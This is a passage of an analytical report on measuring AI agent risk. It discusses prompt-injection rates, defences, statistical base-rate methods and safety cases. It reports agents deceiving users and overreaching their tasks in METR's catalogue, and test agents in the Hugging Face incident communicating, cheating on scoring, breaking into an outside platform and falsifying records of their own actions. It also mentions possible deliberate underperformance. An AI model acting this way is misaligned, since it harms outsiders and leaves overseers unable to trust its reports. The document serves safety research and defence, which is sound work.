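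One reason the catalogue may undercount prompt injections is that victims don't notice them. The owner of an erased database finds out when the site stops working, but someone whose data an agent has copied still has the data. Disclosure accounts for 10 of the 72 field harms, although it was the main result of the demonstrated injections. For prompt injections to be as common as the 62 failures without an attacker, they would need to be 31 times less likely to reach the catalogue. That is a large difference, but it isn't absurd when comparing an unnoticed theft with a public outage.

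Another possibility is that few attackers are active yet. Google searched archived web pages, found few advanced attacks, and concluded that attackers had not yet used the methods published in 2025 on a large scale. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had planted 80.6% of the injections in their main web sample on their own sites. The most widespread template in their wider dataset was an instruction to return random numbers, which would annoy an AI crawler's owner but not steal anything.

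Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google didn't publish the underlying numbers. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. The planted text shows that some attackers now think agents are worth targeting, but not that any agent obeyed it.

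The third explanation is that defences already work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits against released products, and the five models tested caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions where this was recorded. In later rounds of testing, five of eight such exploits succeeded against the older GPT-4.1-mini, so the newer models seem to resist them better. But these were known attacks, and developers have had time to train against them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat defences that had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

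Resistance to prompt injection doesn't imply resistance to attackers in general, as the harm rates in ROGUE-AI show:

| Model | No attacker | Planted instructions | Malicious tool or package |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The last column covers tools and packages that were hostile from the start or changed after the user approved them. They did enough damage that, for three of the five models, replications with an attacker caused more harm overall than replications without one.

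Some of these attacks have a simple remedy. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the description, which changes whenever the text does. Kraishan's census found that the official MCP registry keeps no record of changes to tool descriptions, so the agent's own software would have to check for them.

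### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations could each be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Serious attempts reaching agents | Share that succeed | Thefts an audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims don't notice | Many | Substantial | Many |
| Attackers haven't arrived | Few, perhaps rising | Possibly high | Few |
| Defences work | Many | Low | Few |

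Attempts are the easiest to count. Model providers and email companies could search for planted instructions in the material that agents read, including private messages that no web scan can reach. They would need to repeat the search with the same method, because a better detector could make attacks seem to increase.

To estimate the share of attempted attacks that succeed, researchers could replay real attempts against copies of the targeted agents, with and without each defence. If the attacks failed in both cases, the model itself would be resisting them, and if they failed only with the defence in place, the defence would be stopping them. Researchers should then repeat the test with attackers who can adapt.

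Finding unnoticed thefts requires examining agents that nobody has complained about. An auditor could choose deployments at random and place a fake password where each agent can read it. Any later attempt to use the password would reveal a leak, without relying on the owner to notice it or the agent to report it. The method would miss thefts of other data.

So far, the web scans and the 2 of 180 sessions point to some mixture of effective defences and a lack of attackers, though the catalogues can't rule out widespread unnoticed theft. These explanations may become easier to tell apart as attempts increase. If serious attempts multiplied but prompt injection remained rare among field harms, and random audits still found few thefts, the case for effective defences would be much stronger.

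### METR's catalogue and the Hugging Face break-in

Agents can also act against their users' wishes when no attacker is involved and the cause is not an ordinary accident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR rates each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

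These cases come from a few unusually open sources: 18 from METR's own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, 3 from an OpenAI article, and 2 from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. METR also selected the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions obtained by cheating.

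METR collected the cases for a study of agents used inside AI companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies could redact non-public information and withdraw without public notice. METR warns that much more serious incidents may have gone unreported or undetected.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This conclusion is subject to survivorship bias, because an agent that successfully hid its actions would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

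In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and data. Until then, such behaviour had mostly stayed within test environments. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with METR staff, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

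Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorized access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The break-in was a test that harmed an outsider, so neither "demonstration" nor "field attack" describes it very well. Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was responsible when it published the disclosure on 16 July, and a catalogue compiled that day could easily have listed the break-in as a criminal attack.

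The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read more than a thousand full transcripts, far more than most incident reports draw on. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but the investigators stated that the account mentions every important redaction. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they saw were small, but they show that investigators can't always trust even full transcripts.

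The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. Wang and colleagues did a limited version of this using public information. They gave 70 agents separate tasks, half of them impossible, and listed a shared message board in the agents' settings. Eleven of the 35 agents with impossible tasks used the board to ask for help. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running. This supports the listing as one cause of the unplanned communication, which was the first step in the incident. The researchers could not reproduce the break-in that followed, because it depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

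## Selection effects, base rates and survivorship

Every failure in a red-team report or an incident catalogue happened at least once. Estimating how often it would happen again requires knowing how many attempts were made and which other cases went unrecorded. Statisticians have standard methods for both problems, but these require numbers that studies of agents often leave out.

### What one success shows

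Suppose a red team reports that it made an agent leak a password. The agent might fail in 1 try out of 100, or in only 1 out of 10,000. The likelihood ratio compares these explanations. It is the probability of seeing at least one success if the higher rate is true, divided by the same probability if the lower rate is true. By the repeated-tries formula, the ratio after $n$ independent tries is

$$\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.9999^n}$$

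| Tries | Chance of a success at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a success at 1 in 100 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 1.00005 |

If a red team makes an agent fail at least once in 100 tries, that result favours the higher failure rate by about 64 to 1. In 100,000 tries, an agent with either rate would almost certainly fail at least once, so a failure barely helps to tell the rates apart. A reader who starts out thinking the lower rate is 20 times as likely should think the higher rate is about three times as likely after a failure in 100 tries, but should still favour the lower rate by 20 to 1 after a failure in 100,000 tries.

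Readers often don't know the number of tries. If 100 and 100,000 seem equally likely to them, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so leaving out the number of tries removes most of the evidence about frequency.

A red team can search hard for a working attack and still estimate how often attacks succeed, as long as it reports every try and every success. In 100,000 tries, it would expect about 10 successes if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and about 1,000 if it were 1 in 100, so it could easily tell which rate was closer. If the team reports only that an attack worked, readers can't tell the two rates apart.

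Counting attempts helps less when each attempt builds on the last. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search optimized to find a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. It can also miss a behaviour by searching among the wrong kinds of input. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* about automated red teaming, which finds extreme failures by moving towards prompts that cause them and so provides no estimate of how likely they are in ordinary use. This matters less for attacks, since a real attacker can optimize too, but the result then describes the agent under attack, not in everyday use.

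### When no failure appears

A developer may have the opposite result, a long record without a failure. If each session fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If ten million sessions pass without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 10 million sessions. That rate is low, but a product with a billion sessions a year could still have up to 300 failures a year.

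The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If a detector catches only a share $s$ of failures (its sensitivity, or recall), the bound becomes $3/(ns)$. A detector that catches half of them doubles the bound to 6 per 10 million, and one that catches a tenth raises it to 30 per 10 million. If the detector can never catch a certain type of failure, no number of sessions can bound how often that type occurs.

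A developer can estimate a detector's sensitivity by planting known failures in the records. If the detector catches all 30 planted cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones, especially if a real agent conceals what it did.

Dependence between sessions can weaken the bound much more. Suppose that the 10 million sessions come from 10,000 deployments with 1,000 sessions each, and that a deployment's configuration determines whether its agent fails. Then the developer has effectively observed only 10,000 independent cases, and the upper bound is a thousand times higher, at 3 in 10,000.

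Most dependence is weaker than this. Survey statisticians use an approximate effective sample size, where $m$ is the number of sessions per deployment and $\rho$ is the correlation between sessions in the same deployment:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample from 10 million sessions to about 910,000 and raises the bound from 3 to 33 failures per 10 million sessions.

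Records from the same source are also not fully independent in the Agent Incident Registry. Of the 336 records analyzed, 24% involve realized harm, with a 95% interval of 20% to 29% if every record counts as independent. When Kumar and colleagues treated all records from the same website as one block, the interval widened to 15% to 38%, about as wide as 50 independent records would give.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this reasoning to check whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They examined about 700,000 conversations and found none. The rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 230,000. Their bound was higher, at 0.00286% or about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed only that their audit would catch a new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once.

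That bound still depends on the audit's sensitivity. The main evidence of that sensitivity is that the same audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before an earlier release. But calculator hacking was a single, fairly common behaviour, so this doesn't show that the audit would catch a subtler one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. A model's responses to the same query vary, so each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but positive even if the model behaved well every time somebody tried the query. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows with the number of queries, and the researchers found that this growth is often predictable.

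Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, from many responses or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is among the queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

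In a hypothetical test, the worst query in 100 might elicit the behaviour 1 time in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 might elicit it 1 time in 1,000. If the line continues, the worst query in 100,000 would elicit it about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among as many as 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

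They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that developers write. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks.

Risk can come from many queries that are each unlikely to elicit a behaviour, as well as from the worst query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour is about 63%.

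Two later methods make low probabilities easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chance of a harmful response to a given query at around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one such response in 500. The researchers instead sampled from an unsafe model that often produces harmful responses, then reweighted each response by how likely the tested model was to produce it. If the unsafe model gives a response 10% of the time and the tested model gives it 0.01% of the time, the response counts as a thousandth of a case.

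Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more common ones. To study excessively long answers, they start with random prompts, keep those that produce the longest answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of these, and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the final prompts produce answers over the target length, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.3$, or 3 in 10,000. Their random prompts are strings of word fragments rather than samples of what people write, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

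Developers also need a way to judge such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when the estimated probability is exactly zero.

All of these methods still need realistic inputs. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. For an agent, each sample could be a long session with tools and files, so repeated sampling would take much more compute than for a chatbot.

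### Cases that drop out of the record

The forecasts above start from a known set of queries, but a census or catalogue may already be missing many cases, such as short-lived servers. Suppose developers start 100 MCP servers every day, of which 90 run for one day and 10 run for 100 days. A scan on any given day finds 90 short-lived servers and 1,000 long-lived ones.

If half the short-lived servers and a tenth of the long-lived ones lack a password, then 46% of all the servers that developers start lack one, but only 13% of those in the scan do. The 13% figure correctly describes what an attacker would find on the day of the scan, while the 46% figure is more useful for judging how careful developers are. Researchers can convert between them by scanning repeatedly and weighting each server by the inverse of its lifetime.

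The distortion runs the other way if the most dangerous servers last longest, as Padilla's scans suggested.

An index that leaves out withdrawn products can also understate how often agent products fail badly. If 10 of 100 products fail badly and vendors withdraw 8 of those 10, a later index would include 92 products, of which 2 (about 2%) had failed badly, compared with 10% of the original group. Researchers could avoid this error by listing products at launch and following all of them, even after withdrawal.

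A count of published attacks makes current products look more dangerous than they are if vendors have since fixed many of the flaws. But researchers often give a vendor time to fix a flaw before they publish it, so unfixed flaws may be missing from the literature. A test that uses only published attacks can therefore make a current product look safer than it is.

Incident catalogues leave out successes as well as unreported harm. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work. If a company's approval rule stops 99 out of 100 destructive commands, a catalogue might include only the one that got through, and the rule would then fail in every recorded case.

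### Estimating the cases that no list contains

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the number of unseen cases from the overlap between lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. With $n_1$ cases on one list, $n_2$ on another and $m$ on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

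Suppose one researcher lists 100 agent incidents, another lists 80, and 20 incidents are on both lists. The first list contains a quarter of the incidents on the second, so it probably contains about a quarter of all incidents, and the estimated total is 400. The two lists contain 160 different incidents, which leaves 240 that neither researcher found.

This works if the population stays the same while the researchers make their lists, and if they can tell when two entries describe the same case. An incident's presence on one list must not make it more likely to appear on the other. The incidents must also be about equally easy to find for at least one of the researchers.

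Lists based on news coverage violate the last two conditions. Suppose there were 400 incidents, but the press reported only 100 of them. Two researchers each find 80 of the reported incidents, and 64 are on both lists. The formula gives

$$\hat N=\frac{80\times80}{64}=100$$

This number is correct for the incidents that the press reported, but it leaves out the other 300. Both researchers depend on the same journalists, so their lists overlap heavily and look nearly complete.

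Kumar and colleagues rule out using the duplicate reports in the Agent Incident Registry to estimate how many events went undisclosed, because their sources overlap and were not a random sample. Merging reports of the same event prevents double counting, but it doesn't account for undisclosed events.

An overlap can also be too small. If one list specializes in coding agents and the other in office assistants, few incidents will be on both, and the formula will overestimate the total. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still can't estimate how many incidents had no chance of reaching any list.

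Two scans of the internet on the same day would be a better use of capture-recapture, if they found servers in different ways and could match them by address. Two red teams could also test the same product without sharing results. If they found 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common, the estimate would be 20 flaws in all, including 4 that neither team found. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams are more likely to find the easy flaws.

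### Combining a census with a competition

A rough calculation shows how much each kind of evidence contributes to an estimate of risk. Kapner and colleagues found that 2.5% of the agent setups in their collection of public repositories let the agent run a broad class of commands without asking. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. Nobody knows how many such attempts an agent faces in a year, so the calculation assumes rates of 0.01, 1 and 100 per year. At the lowest rate, one setup in a hundred faces a single attempt each year.

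If $p$ is the success rate and $k$ the number of tries, the yearly probability that a randomly chosen setup has a broad grant and suffers a successful attack is

$$0.025\times\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]$$

| Tries per setup per year | At 0.5% success per try | At 8.5% success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 470 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |

The highest estimate is 20,000 times the lowest. Among 100,000 setups, the highest would mean 2,500 with a successful attack each year, and the lowest would mean about one every eight years. Most of the range comes from the number of tries. At the lower success rate, going from 0.01 to 100 tries raises the risk almost 8,000-fold, whereas choosing the most vulnerable model over the least vulnerable one raises it at most 17-fold.

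The calculation rests on assumptions that are probably wrong to some degree:

| Assumption | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| 2.5% of agents in use have a broad grant | The repositories were not a random sample, and nobody measured whether people run these setups |
| The competition's success rates apply to these setups | The datasets describe different systems: one covers configuration files for coding agents, the other simulated agents with many kinds of task |
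| Real attacks are as good as the competition's | Participants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to cause |
| A successful injection can use the grant | The planted instruction may lead to some other action, or a sandbox or company policy may block the command |
| Setups without a broad grant carry no risk | Many attacks in the competition needed no such grant, so the total risk of injection is higher |
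| Tries are independent, and every setup receives the same number | Attackers learn from failures and may seek out exposed setups |
| The rates stay the same all year | Models, settings and attacks change |

Of the 533 setups with the kind of component where such grants can appear, 12.6% had a broad one. Using those setups as the denominator, instead of all setups, would make every figure in the first table about five times as high. Counting similarly broad permissions inside skills would raise the share of all setups from 2.5% to 6.2%. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about tries.

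The result is also a probability of a successful attack, not a measure of harm, which would depend on whether the attack reached valuable credentials or an empty test machine. The table is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure next, above all the number of attacks per agent, than for predicting losses.

### What software security does with base rates

Software security faced the same problem earlier. Its researchers publish far more vulnerabilities than attackers use, and companies can't fix them all at once. The standard public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), now has more than 318,000 entries. The share that attackers have exploited depends on which entries count and how long attackers have had to use them:

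| Measure | Exploited | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government list of known exploited flaws, December 2024 | 1,228 | About 260,000 CVE entries | 0.5% |
| NIST estimate, flaws published since March 2023 | 1,006 | 66,125 | 1.5% |
| NIST estimate, flaws of all ages | 39,925 | 273,979 | 14.6% |

Mell and Spring (2025) report these figures in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* and cite an earlier study that put the share at 5%. The government list includes only flaws that affect federal agencies or critical infrastructure and have an available remedy. The estimates for older flaws are higher partly because attackers have had more time to exploit them, but those estimates also rest on less accurate data.

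VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Some of the 495 may have been public for years, so the 1.4% isn't the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers will eventually exploit.

The share of known flaws that cause harm can fall without the danger falling. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year as AI models searched old code, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a third, even though more flaws were exploited. If AI also helps red teams find more agent failures, the share of demonstrated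 failures that ever hurt anyone could fall too, without agents becoming safer.

A flaw on a list of exploited flaws isn't necessarily a common problem either. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known exploited vulnerabilities never appear in attacks on more than 1 in 5,000 organizations, and that fewer than 5% affect more than 1 in 10.

Many companies use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age, online mentions and whether anyone has published code for an attack. Security companies supply the training data from sensors on their customers' networks, so the model can learn which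 features have tended to precede attacks.

Most vulnerabilities are very unlikely to be exploited, so a good score mainly has to identify the few exceptions. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, reports that the version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. The previous version scored 0.514, a random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. Empirical Security compares EPSS with a policy of fixing everything rated 7 or more out of 10 for severity, which could require a company to act on over half of all published vulnerabilities.

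A flaw that is unlikely to be exploited in any one month can still be likely to be exploited over a longer period. Mell and Spring combined successive EPSS scores to estimate whether a flaw had ever been exploited. For one flaw in a WordPress plug-in, no 30-day score exceeded 16%, but 20 scores together implied a 70% chance of exploitation at some point. Their calculation treats the periods as independent, so it can magnify small errors that the scores share. They had no public dataset to test the results against.

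EPSS has gaps that an equivalent for agents would probably share. It predicts attempts that sensors can observe, successful or not, and it deliberately ignores past exploitation, which makes its scores too low for flaws that attackers have already used. Still, it estimates something close to the missing trigger rate. A similar system for agents would need a shared list of weaknesses and a network of sensors across many organizations that could recognize attacks on agents.

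### Attackers who change the base rate

A base rate measured in ordinary use can become useless once an attacker knows how to cause the failure. Suppose an unusual sentence makes an agent reveal its credentials, and the sentence occurs by chance in 1 in 100 million sessions. Ten million clean sessions would be unsurprising, and the rule of three would correctly give a low upper bound on the failure rate. An attacker who discovers the sentence could put it in 10,000 emails the next day. The agent would not have changed, but its inputs would no longer come from the population the developer sampled.

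Attackers also choose the weaknesses that suit them. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real-world exploitation concentrates in a small, high-impact subset of vulnerabilities. An average success rate over many agents or scenarios can therefore understate the risk to the most attractive targets. If attackers can tell which model an agent runs, they will prefer a model with an 8.5% attack success rate to one with a 0.5% rate.

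Attackers can also respond to defences, as in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt, and say that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that the median time from a software vulnerability's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, even though researchers were publishing many more vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

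The low counts of attacks on agents so far could rise quickly if stealing from agents became profitable. Researchers should therefore date any estimate of the trigger rate, describe the agents it covers, and measure the rate again after a working attack becomes public. Ordinary hazards, such as dead links and missing files, are more predictable because they don't adapt to new defences. For these, last year's rate is a reasonable guide to this year's as long as agents do similar work with similar permissions.

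## How each kind of evidence enters a safety case

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent usually can't wait for a reliable trigger rate. It can instead write a safety case, which explains why the evidence it already has is enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

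### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result or data from use, establishes a fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent cannot delete customer data. Its evidence is a permissions file that gives the agent no access to the customer database, and its argument is that a program cannot delete anything from a database it cannot access. The claim holds only under certain operating conditions, such as the agent always running under its own restricted account. A defeater is an objection that would undo the claim or break the argument if it were true, for example that a script the agent can read contains an old database password.

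A safety case is supposed to list its unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 defeaters in a trial case for a coding agent, 17 of them unresolved.

### A sketch for a coding agent

Their case concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They assign half of this probability to human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes and a quarter to scheming.

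Barrett and colleagues developed only the scheming branch in detail, and within it mainly the danger that harmful code reaches the robots. That danger alone takes up the branch's whole allowance of 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct harm by the agent to the company's own systems. They acknowledge that they haven't yet divided the allowance. They also don't derive the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the evidence for their main controls is still "to be gathered". They therefore use the case to decide whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent.

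To fill in the missing branch, a company could make the top claim that the chance of the agent destroying or disclosing production data will stay below a stated limit for three months. The operating conditions would specify one model version, one set of tools and permissions, and the machines on which the agent may run.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Production credentials are kept apart from the agent | Inventory of everything the agent can read | A password copied into an old script |
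| The agent can't act outside its sandbox | Red-team attempts, with the testers' skill, access and hours | One successful escape |
| Checks stop destructive changes | Share of planted harmful changes that the checks catch | Several checks with the same blind spot |
| Failures that get past the checks are rare | Operating record with the same configuration | Unmonitored sessions |
| Staff can stop the agent and restore data in time | Timed drills | Damage that nobody notices for weeks |

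The argument also has to include an explanation of how the claims combine. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one administrator's mistake can disable both, they could fail together as often as 1 time in 100.

### Census data and operating conditions

A census is the natural way to check whether production credentials are kept apart, because that depends on configuration. The census has to cover the company's own machines. Kapner and colleagues found that 15.4% of public agent setups had a security exposure, which can't support or refute a claim about one company but can help in choosing which settings to check first.

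One machine with a readable production password refutes the claim that no agent can reach production credentials. Supporting that claim requires a complete inventory, because a sample can miss such machines. If an auditor picks 300 of a company's 3,000 machines at random and finds no readable production password, up to 28 of the 3,000 could still have one, at 95% confidence. The sample can therefore support only the weaker claim that few agents can reach production credentials.

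An inventory that seems complete can still miss agents. Canale and Soulis's detector caught intermittently active agents in only about one scan in three, so a single scan is poor evidence that a company has found all its agents. Developers also add credentials and tools after an audit. The safety case therefore needs a check that runs for as long as its claim is meant to hold.

### Successful and failed attacks

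A successful attack refutes any claim that such an attack is impossible. An event from ordinary life can also refute a claim of impossibility. In a safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples that involved no concealment. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

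The CrowdStrike example is convincing and is enough on its own as a counterexample, even though Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

A successful attack does not necessarily disprove a claim that failures are rare, because rare failures are still possible. The number of flaws that a red team finds also does not determine how often an agent will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

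Red teams can also measure how well safeguards work. Barrett and colleagues propose planting harmful code across two to five separate changes and counting how often the checks detect it. They would tell the attackers which attempts failed and let them try again. Another proposed test compares reviewers who see the agent's explanation of its code with reviewers who don't, since a persuasive explanation might make them less careful.

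A failed attack supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the attackers would have succeeded against a weak system. Suppose a skilled team with full access would break a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a sound one never. If the team fails, the result is ten times as likely with a sound safeguard as with a weak one:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{1-0.1}\approx1.1$$

The second ratio assumes a team that would break a weak safeguard only 10% of the time, so the team's failure is almost no evidence that the safeguard is strong. A company can estimate this chance by giving the testers a copy of the system with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it. Without such a check, a report should at least state the testers' experience, what they could see and change, and how long they tried.

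The DeepMind reviewers used similar reasoning but gave no numbers, because they thought the probabilities too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked stealth in deployment. Nobody had ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, and it wasn't clear whether the deployed system would have tools or memory that the tested one lacked.

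### The argument from a clean operating record

A company might also argue that its agent is safe because it has worked for months without serious harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far such an argument can go. They assume that failures occur at a constant rate and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least $t$ more is

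$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. Someone with no other evidence must observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report from the research organization RAND, applies what amounts to the rule of three to self-driving cars. Under this rule, the number of failure-free miles needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Americans die in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

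The same rule works for agent sessions, if they are independent and comparable:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 120 | 3 hours | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month | 43 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years | 8 years |

The first row matches Zhao's example claim that a customer-support assistant seriously mishandles fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. An operating record can easily support a claim like that.

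RobotCorp's target would require a risk per session close to one in a billion. If its agent ran 1,000 sessions a day, it would run about 90,000 in three months, and keeping the total risk below 1 in 10,000 would require a risk per session of about 1 in 900 million. RobotCorp also counts harm over the whole life of its robots, so nobody could be sure that a session had caused no harm until the robots running code from that session had gone out of service.

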